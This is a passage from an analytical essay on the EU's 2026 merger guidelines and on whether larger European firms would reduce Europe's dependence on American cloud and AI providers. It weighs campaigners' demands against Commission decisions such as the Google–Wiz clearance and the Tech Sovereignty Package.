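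Companies' lawyers think the draft is already biased against their clients. Linklaters complains in *The EC's draft merger guidelines* of "more demanding conditions on benefits than on harms". The draft partly supports this complaint. The Commission does not always have to quantify the harm to consumers, whereas the merging companies must show that the benefits would offset that harm "on a lasting basis". But the draft sets the same standard of evidence for both sides, and the companies usually hold the evidence about their own plans.

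### The new guidelines

The Commission published its draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026 and adopted the final version on 7 December. They apply to mergers that companies notify from 1 January 2027. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, said of the project in Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026): "We don't change the regulation, but we evolve in the way we read it."

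Journalists could reasonably disagree about the direction of the change. On the day of adoption The Brussels Times ran one article under a headline about the EU easing its merger rules, and another, The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026), on the ways in which they had become stricter. BEP and DMW got some of what they wanted in the draft, but not the changes that would have done most to shift the balance:

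| Demand | The draft of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reverse the burden of proof | Rejected: the Commission must still prove harm |
| Weigh the size of a possible harm against its probability | Rejected: harm must be more likely than not |
| Use financial analysis | Partly met: high profit margins count as a sign of market power |
| Count effects on workers | Partly met: labour markets are among the new considerations |
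| Count media plurality and sustainability | Partly met: both count where firms compete on them |
| Look at digital ecosystems | Partly met: a section covers purchases that entrench a dominant firm |

In the draft, the European Commission also credits merger control with "maintaining a balance of power that is essential to democratic societies", which is close to BEP's own view. But it treats plurality and sustainability mainly as things that customers want and firms compete to provide. BEP would probably like them to count even where customers do not care about them.

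EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) lists what the Commission presented as the key elements of the final guidelines. They largely match the draft's and include sustainability, but the list does not mention the burden of proof, financial analysis or labour markets.

#### Scale and efficiencies

BEP's biggest setback was on size. In the draft, the Commission supports mergers that add "procompetitive scale" while keeping competition effective. Its examples include firms with complementary activities in different countries, research projects too large for either firm alone, and companies that need to grow to challenge a few global incumbents. A German and a Spanish company that make different railway parts could expect the Commission to view their merger favourably, but two supermarket chains in the same city could not, because the Commission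 distinguishes the benefits of scale from an increase in market power. If a merger that adds scale also harms competition, the firms must still prove that the benefits outweigh the harm.

This may be more a change of emphasis than of law, though emphasis can matter in a close case. The European Round Table for Industry, a group of large companies, welcomed the draft's recognition of scale but acknowledged that scale "has always been a part of the Commission's analysis" (ERT, 2026). The Open Markets Institute, which signed the 2024 letter to Draghi with BEP, praised much of the draft but feared that companies would learn to use the right vocabulary. In *'Magic Words' Risk Undermining Significant Progress in Merger Review Guidelines*, the institute's European director, Max von Thun, warns of "loopholes that could undermine the whole project".

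The draft still requires efficiencies to be verifiable, depend on the merger and benefit consumers. It adds "dynamic" efficiencies, as do the final guidelines. These include stronger incentives to invest or innovate, and their benefits may take longer to arrive. If two drug companies merge, for example, patients may pay more next year in return for a treatment that might appear in ten years. The Commission then has to weigh a likely, early loss against an uncertain, distant gain, and BEP asked it to distrust claims about such gains.

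Before the draft came out, Ribera said in The Capitol Forum's *Ribera* (2026) that the Commission would not approve deals because of companies' "wishful thinking". That is close to BEP's position, but it describes how she intends to apply the rules, and a later commissioner could be more easily persuaded. DMW had called for a firmer limit, under which the Commission would reject claims about scale and innovation whenever they would justify more concentration by a dominant firm, and would be wary of accepting such claims in return for promises that are hard to monitor. Draghi had set a similar limit on his innovation defence.

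#### Resilience

The draft defines resilience as the ability of the EU's market to keep serving customers through serious shocks. The Commission accepts that a merger can help or hurt it. Two producers of a drug ingredient might be able to afford another factory if they merged, or they might close one of their two existing factories and leave hospitals with a single source. The Commission can therefore consider BEP's worry about single points of failure alongside the industrial argument for merging.

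Resilience is easier to claim than to measure. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported that the EU's top competition official said in September 2026 that the final text would explain how environmental resilience could help a merger win approval. The consumer federation BEUC (2026) welcomed several parts of the draft but did not want the guidelines to become "a vehicle for advancing industrial or political objectives at consumers' expense". BEUC's concern also applies to BEP's list, because if the Commission may count sustainability and jobs against a merger, companies will ask it to count them in favour of one.

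#### Start-ups and the Innovation Shield

The final guidelines include the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions. DMW had urged the Commission not to require proof that the buyer intended to shut the product down, because such proof is almost impossible to get. The network also pointed out that a buyer can keep a product but underfund it, or steer it away from competing with the buyer's other services. Its example is Skype, the video-calling service that Microsoft bought in 2011 and closed in 2025, after developing Teams. That is a long gap for a killer acquisition, but by DMW's reasoning the loss of a rival matters whatever Microsoft originally planned.

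Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *The EU's Draft Merger Guidelines and the "Innovation Shield"* describes the draft as moving in this direction. By its account, the Commission would worry less about whether the start-up's product survives and more about whether owning it makes the buyer harder to challenge.

At the same time the Commission introduced an "Innovation Shield", which protects some purchases of small innovative companies and some mergers involving research projects from intervention. How much this helps large companies depends on who may use it. According to Skadden's *EC's Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026), where the firms' research overlapped, eligibility under the draft depended on whether there were at least three independent competitors and on market shares, with thresholds of 25% and 40%. A buyer of a start-up with a research project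 could also use the shield, unless it was the largest firm in the market or a "gatekeeper", a large platform that the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act.

In the invented market above, the leader, with a 45% share, could not have used this route to buy the start-up, even though the deal met the HHI threshold. The deal could still have gone ahead if an ordinary review found no harm. Freshfields objected to excluding gatekeepers and the largest firms from parts of the shield. These firms are often the most likely buyers, so excluding them may lower the price founders can expect from a sale. It also makes selling to a smaller rival more attractive, which BEP would want.

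The exclusion may not have survived in the final guidelines. The Commission's announcement of them describes the shield as for "unproblematic mergers involving R&D projects and innovative startups" and does not name any buyers who cannot use it. If the largest firms can now use the shield to buy young rivals, official policy will have moved closer to what DMW most feared for start-ups. If they cannot, the shield is mostly a convenience for deals that the Commission would have cleared anyway.

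Even strict guidelines do little about acquisitions below the turnover thresholds. DMW cites the attempt by Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, to buy the cancer-test developer Grail. The network calls this a killer-acquisition case, but the Commission's main concern was that Illumina would cut off Grail's rivals, which needed its machines. The case better illustrates the limits of the Commission's power. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022, but two years later the Court of Justice held that the Commission had lacked the authority to review it. DMW accepts that new guidelines cannot solve this and calls for a separate reform to let the Commission examine deals below the thresholds without relying on national authorities.

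## Whether larger firms would make Europe independent in AI and cloud computing

Supporters of European champions also argue on political grounds that larger European firms would free Europe from its reliance on American ones. That reliance is easiest to measure in cloud computing, in which customers rent storage, software and processing power in someone else's data centres. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) puts European providers' share of the EU cloud market at 29% in 2017 and 15% since 2022. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than 70%.

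Foreign governments can exploit this reliance. When Washington sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court, judges lost access to electronic payments and other services. Von Thun's *Europe is starting to break up with US big tech* describes the case of one of these judges, Beti Hohler, a Slovenian living in the Netherlands. On 12 June 2026 the US government cut non-Americans off from two of the world's most advanced AI models, according to Truth on the Market's *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds*.

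### What technological sovereignty means

Technological sovereignty is Europe's ability to run and choose its essential technology without being exposed to coercion by a foreign state or firm. The European Commission's broader definition includes the ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies, which makes sovereignty partly an industrial goal. Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad (2026), in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty*, stress meaningful choice without lock-in.

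Neither idea is the same as market share. A hospital that could move its records from an American cloud to a European one in a weekend would be fairly safe, even if it never did so and the American company's market share stayed the same. European providers could also double their share while a ministry remained dependent on a foreign supplier because the ministry's software ran only on that supplier's systems.

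European ownership does not guarantee independence either. The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) gives the example of OVH, a cloud company based in the EU, which faced a Canadian order to produce data it held there. Ownership still matters, since Washington has more ways to put pressure on Amazon than on a French company with little American business, but the French company may still depend on American chips and software.

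### The argument in steps

BEP has not set out its whole argument about technology in one place. Some of the steps come from its own briefing with LobbyControl and Rebalance Now, and others from its network or its allies:

- A few companies control things that others need, such as computing power, data and access to users. Digital Merger Watch explains this most fully. The briefing refers more briefly to "choke points".
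- Merging European firms leaves that control in place. This is mainly an inference from the briefing, but allies come close to it. According to Project Syndicate's *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty*, which the Open Markets Institute carries on its site, American giants could buy or eliminate even a successful new generation of European start-ups.
- A European giant could dominate its own customers. BEP and its partners say this themselves.
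- Europe should therefore separate cloud services from the tech giants, require open connections between services and protect smaller suppliers. This also comes from the briefing, although the three groups only suggest the open connections, by saying that their argument for common standards and fair access in telecoms could apply to cloud computing.

Going by the Commission's market shares, if every European cloud provider merged into one company, it would have 15% of the market, and customers who wanted a European supplier would have only one. The merged company could spread the cost of its software over more customers and might win some from Amazon. But the merger would not make it easier for Amazon's customers to leave, which is the problem open connections address. So scale might help Europe, but it is a slow and uncertain way to reduce lock-in.

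The demand to protect smaller suppliers comes from a worry that subsidies meant for them will end up with dominant firms. If a government gives €1 million to a small software company that can reach customers only through a dominant platform, the platform's owner can raise its fees and take much of the money. Balanced Economy Project, LobbyControl and Rebalance Now cite an Oxfam Deutschland survey that listed 40 conditions and fees, many of them very unfair, that dominant supermarkets could impose on small suppliers. A software company with no other route to its customers would be in a similar position.

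### How established companies absorb AI

An established technology company can train AI models in its own data centres, pay for them from its profits and offer them to the users it already has. A start-up has to get computing power, money and users elsewhere, sometimes from the company it hopes to beat. Digital Merger Watch argues that large companies have used these advantages to absorb a technology that might have challenged them, and have mostly confined it to incremental improvements to existing products.

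The second half of that claim looks wrong. In June the US government restricted the two models, both made by the American developer Anthropic, because it feared people would use them for cyberattacks. Models that raise such fears are more than small improvements to existing products. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI are also new companies, not divisions of old ones. They do rely on partnerships with large technology companies for capital and computing power, so the first half of the claim holds up better.

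DMW also reports that "Big Tech" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) bought at least 191 companies between 2019 and 2025, including start-ups in AI and cloud computing. Twenty-seven were European. The Commission investigated eight of the deals, four of them in depth. The companies abandoned one of these deals, Amazon's planned purchase of the robot maker iRobot, after the Commission objected.

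By this count, the Commission looked at only about 4% of the deals, but the count doesn't measure how many of the deals did harm. DMW adds that nearly two-thirds of the acquired companies shut down their websites, but the buyer may have either discontinued the product or moved it to its own site. Many start-ups also fail without being bought. Measuring harm would require comparing the acquired companies with similar independent ones, as Stiebale and Szücs did.

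Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014, when Britain was still in the EU, and the Commission did not review the deal. DeepMind went on to develop Google's Gemini models. Europe may have lost a future champion, or DeepMind may have needed Google's money and computers to get that far.

#### Shaxson's work on Google

Counting acquisitions also misses looser ties. In *Google's hidden empire*, Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) used the financial database PitchBook to compare the five companies. Google's acquisitions fell from 39 in 2014 to three in 2024, but its investments, meaning minority stakes or other support, rose from 20 in 2010 to a peak of 743 in 2022. They found 5,899 Google investments through 2024, more than 60% of the total for all five companies.

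"Empire" is a strong word for this, because Google for Startups, a support programme, accounts for 57.8% of Google's investments between 2015 and 2024, and some of its help is grants that give Google no voting shares. The figures are better evidence of Google's reach than of its control. Grants can still make start-ups dependent on Google. For example, Google gives some start-ups free credits for its cloud, and a company that builds its product there may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out. Blankertz and colleagues had no data on how many start-ups received only credits, so their total may be too low.

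They expect AI to make the problem worse, because it favours rich companies that own several layers of the technology. They think the Commission misses this danger because its economists worry mainly about mergers between direct competitors. In 2008 the Commission cleared Google's purchase of DoubleClick, which supplied the technology for placing advertisements on websites, after concluding that Google could not use it to shut out rivals. American courts have since found that Google illegally monopolised parts of that business. The Commission's forecast was seriously wrong, but we can't infer from one case how often it makes such errors.

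### How much money is at stake

In their 2024 briefing the three groups estimated that Google would earn about €50 billion from advertising in Europe that year. They reached the figure in three steps:

- Google's worldwide advertising sales in the first quarter of 2024 were $61.7 billion. At $1.08 to the euro, that is about €57 billion.
- Google attributed 30% of its revenue to Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The groups used GDP figures to estimate Europe's part at 21% of the worldwide total, and 0.21 × €57 billion is about €12 billion.
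- Four such quarters make €48 billion, which they rounded to €50 billion.

This is a reasonable rough estimate of revenue. It may be a little low, since advertisers usually spend more before Christmas than in the first quarter.

But a break-up would release far less. The groups claim only that breaking Google's hold on advertising technology could release "many billions" to European publishers. Much of Google's advertising revenue comes from its search results and YouTube, which it would keep. That revenue also includes money Google passes on to other websites, and whoever ran the advertising auctions after a break-up would still charge for them.

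Google's advertising fee is a better place to start. In *EU vs. US or People vs. Billionaires?* (2025), Shaxson writes that Google estimates it keeps 35% of what advertisers spend through its system. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they spend €10 billion a year this way in Europe. Google would keep €3.5 billion. If competition cut the fee to 20%, advertisers and publishers would share a gain of €1.5 billion. That would mean a lot to local newspapers, but it is only 3% of €50 billion.

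A break-up also looks less likely than it did in 2024. In September 2026 Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute analysed the American remedies in the case, which imposed rules on Google's conduct but left its advertising technology business intact. CEPA's *Tech Antitrust Slams Into an AI Wall* presents such rules as more realistic than break-ups in fast-changing markets. Shaxson and his co-authors have a good counterexample in Fitbit, the maker of fitness trackers. The Commission let Google buy the company in return for promises lasting at least ten years, but those promises matter less and less as Fitbit loses users.

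### A separate cloud company would still be American

The three groups want to separate cloud services from the tech giants, to stop the giants from using power in one market to win another. For example, a company that sells both office software and cloud computing can charge customers more for running the software on a rival's cloud. An independent software company would have no reason to do that, so a European cloud provider would have a better chance of winning the customer.

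Separating the cloud businesses from their parent companies would protect Europeans better from a powerful company than from a hostile government. The cloud businesses would not shrink. Amazon's, for example, would start with the same customers it has now. It would also remain under American law, including the CLOUD Act, which can force American companies to hand over data they store abroad. An American president who wanted to cut Europe off could order three independent cloud companies to do so as easily as three divisions of larger ones.

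Shaxson would probably reply that the two dangers are connected, since he argues that private monopoly chokepoints can become geopolitical ones. He writes that if nobody owned a whole social media platform and its algorithm, no single owner could hold Europeans hostage. This is persuasive about an owner such as Elon Musk, but less so about the US government, which has authority over all the American owners. Shaxson also rejects the idea of a contest between Europe and America, and sees ordinary people on both continents facing the same oligarchs. From that point of view, an American cloud company is less of a worry if it is small enough to control.

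He has since put more emphasis on the American state. In an article for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, Shaxson and Rock wrote that the Trump administration was using companies like Google as "an arm of U.S. state power overseas". They urged the Commission to block Google's largest ever acquisition, its $32 billion purchase of Wiz. Wiz is an Israeli-American security company that monitors its customers' systems on several clouds, and they feared that Google would gain valuable data from its rivals' clouds as well as its own.

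The Commission cleared Google's purchase of Wiz without conditions on 10 February 2026. Commissioner Ribera said that Google is behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud infrastructure and that customers can still switch providers, according to Reuters' *Google secures EU antitrust approval for $32 billion Wiz acquisition* (2026). Campaigners objected in SOMO's *EU sides with Big Tech* that the Commission had ignored the lessons of past under-enforcement and the growing risks of concentration in the cloud. Google completed the purchase on 11 March, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026).

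Whether or not the decision was right for competition, blocking Google's purchase of Wiz would have done little to make Europe more independent. Wiz's European customers would still have relied on a foreign company, though a less powerful one than Google.

### Could smaller firms afford advanced AI?

Training the most advanced AI models takes enormous amounts of money and computing power. Radic (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty*, argues that Europe's fragmented markets and heavy regulation make it much harder to raise such sums than in the United States. Meyers (2025), in *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?*, notes that even supporters of a complete set of European technologies, from data centres to software, put its cost at €300 billion. The Commission's proposed Competitiveness Fund would provide about €55 billion for digital projects. (Amazon, Apple and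 Microsoft were among the organisations that supported Meyers's project, but the €300 billion estimate comes from the other side of the debate.)

This is the strongest reason to doubt that a market of small firms would be enough, but it is a weak argument for mergers. If ten European AI companies with €1 billion each merged, they would have the same €10 billion in total as before. The merged company could avoid paying for the same research ten times and might attract investors who had ignored the separate firms, but it would still have far fewer resources than the American giants.

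Smaller firms can also share computers without merging. The EU and its members are funding 19 "AI Factories", centres that often give start-ups and universities free or subsidised computing time. They also plan much larger "gigafactories". This fits BEP's preference for many firms with access to common infrastructure. Shared computing should help companies that adapt AI models or build products on them, but it is less clear that it could support a rival to the most advanced American models.

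#### Mistral, DeepL and Schwarz

Mistral, a French developer of language models, is the obvious candidate for a European AI champion. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in 2023. It grew by raising money rather than by merging with a large European rival. American venture capital firms led its early funding rounds, and Microsoft took a small stake in 2024 and began offering Mistral's models on its cloud. In September 2025 ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production machines, invested €1.3 billion and became the largest shareholder.

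Mistral's early history supports BEP's view that a European firm can grow without looser merger control. ASML's investment also shows that a large European company can back a smaller one without buying it. But Mistral's foreign funding supports the objection about capital, and the company still depends on American hardware. The computing service of its own that it announced in June 2025, to be based in France, would run on Nvidia chips, and a merger with another European AI developer would not have changed that.

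DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, had made sovereignty a selling point, but in April 2026 it told paying customers that it would work with Amazon's cloud and no longer process data only on its own servers. *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, published by Tech Policy Press, uses the case to argue that Europe's attempts to build its own AI may deepen its dependence on American clouds. The case is awkward for supporters of European champions because DeepL is successful and still needs someone else's infrastructure.

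A third case is harder to reconcile with BEP's argument. Fortune (2026) reported that the Dutch central bank has chosen Schwarz Digits to support its cloud services. Schwarz Digits belongs to the group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, so this European alternative came from a very large company in a sector that BEP criticises. Its parent's size probably helped it pay for data centres. But the group did not have to buy a competing cloud provider to enter the market, and its entry gave customers another choice.

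### The Tech Sovereignty Package

On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package, which contains a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, a second Chips Act to strengthen semiconductor production, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digital technology in the energy sector. According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), the headline figures are €120 billion for semiconductors and €200 billion for data centres, but these are mostly targets for money still to be raised.

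Under the cloud proposal, governments would assign each public service an assurance level based on their assessment of how badly a foreign power could disrupt it or spy on its data. At the basic level, the provider would have to store and process data in the EU. More sensitive services, such as defence, would require greater independence from other countries, and the strictest rules would exclude foreign providers.

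The direct effect on the market would be small. In the Centre for European Reform's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, Zach Meyers reports the Commission's estimate that non-EU providers would lose access to between 1% and 10% of government cloud contracts. Member states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with the big American cloud providers. If 1–10% of that moved to European providers, they would gain roughly €0.1–1.1 billion, perhaps over several years. Analysts expect the whole European cloud market to reach €200 billion by 2028.

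Meyers also doubts that European providers could easily meet the strictest rules. When the Commission recently bought "sovereign" cloud services, it found no European company that could do without foreign-controlled hardware. The proposal relaxes that condition, but a provider seeking the most sensitive contracts would still have to show that no foreign company or country controls the development of its software. American companies have more money and experience, so they may meet the lower levels more easily than their smaller European rivals.

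The package shares part of BEP's diagnosis. The European Commission warns that high concentration and lock-in by a few non-EU companies may weaken competition and slow innovation, and it wants users to be able to switch providers without prohibitive costs. But the package does not propose separating cloud services from the tech giants. Truth on the Market objects that the cloud act would not have helped when the US government restricted access to AI models in June, because a rule about where governments store their data does not give Europe a model of its own.

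#### Who would pay?

Reducing dependence may make European companies less productive. A manufacturer that has to replace a good American service with a worse or more expensive European one becomes less able to compete with manufacturers elsewhere. Meyers argues that Europe's growth depends on adopting technology faster, wherever it comes from, and Radic warns of "second-rate substitutes".

This objection applies less to BEP's proposals than to a rule to buy European. Open connections would let the manufacturer keep the American service and leave only if it became too expensive or unreliable. They would take work, because engineers have to agree on standards and keep different systems compatible. Switching could also still be difficult for users whose software relies on features only one cloud offers, since rebuilding software is harder than moving data. Still, European users would get some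 protection without having to give up the best product. The package instead limits the burden by concentrating on public contracts and leaving most private companies free to choose.

### Enforcing the rules against American pressure

BEP also wants the EU to use the laws it already has. In AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty* (2025), BEP and other groups urged the Commission president to resist American threats of tariffs and export controls against countries that regulate American technology companies. Shaxson signed as an individual. The signatories asked her to continue investigations under competition law, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful and illegal content. They also wanted the Commission to consider restricting American access to critical European technology and using the Anti-Coercion Instrument,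 a law that allows the EU to retaliate against economic pressure.

Balanced Economy Project's *BEP Joins Civil Society Letter Urging EU to Stand Firm* repeats the call for investigations and the use of the instrument, but leaves out the export controls. Retaliation could deter Washington, since Europe makes some things America needs. It could also provoke the cut-off Europeans fear, while they have few alternatives. And if the Commission punishes American companies in response to tariffs, those companies can more plausibly claim that its competition cases are political too. Scott (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty in Europe Rests on Antitrust Battles Against US Tech*, already describes antitrust enforcement as a new weapon in the EU's pursuit of digital sovereignty.

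Ordinary enforcement carries less of that risk, but it has been slow. In March 2025 the Commission told Google that its search engine appeared to break the Digital Markets Act's ban on favouring its own services. A year later von der Leyen reportedly intervened to postpone the penalties. BEP and more than 30 other groups wrote to her in protest, according to BEP's *BEP Joins Coalition Urging EU to Enforce Digital Markets Act Penalties*. By then the investigation had lasted two years, twice as long as the law suggests.
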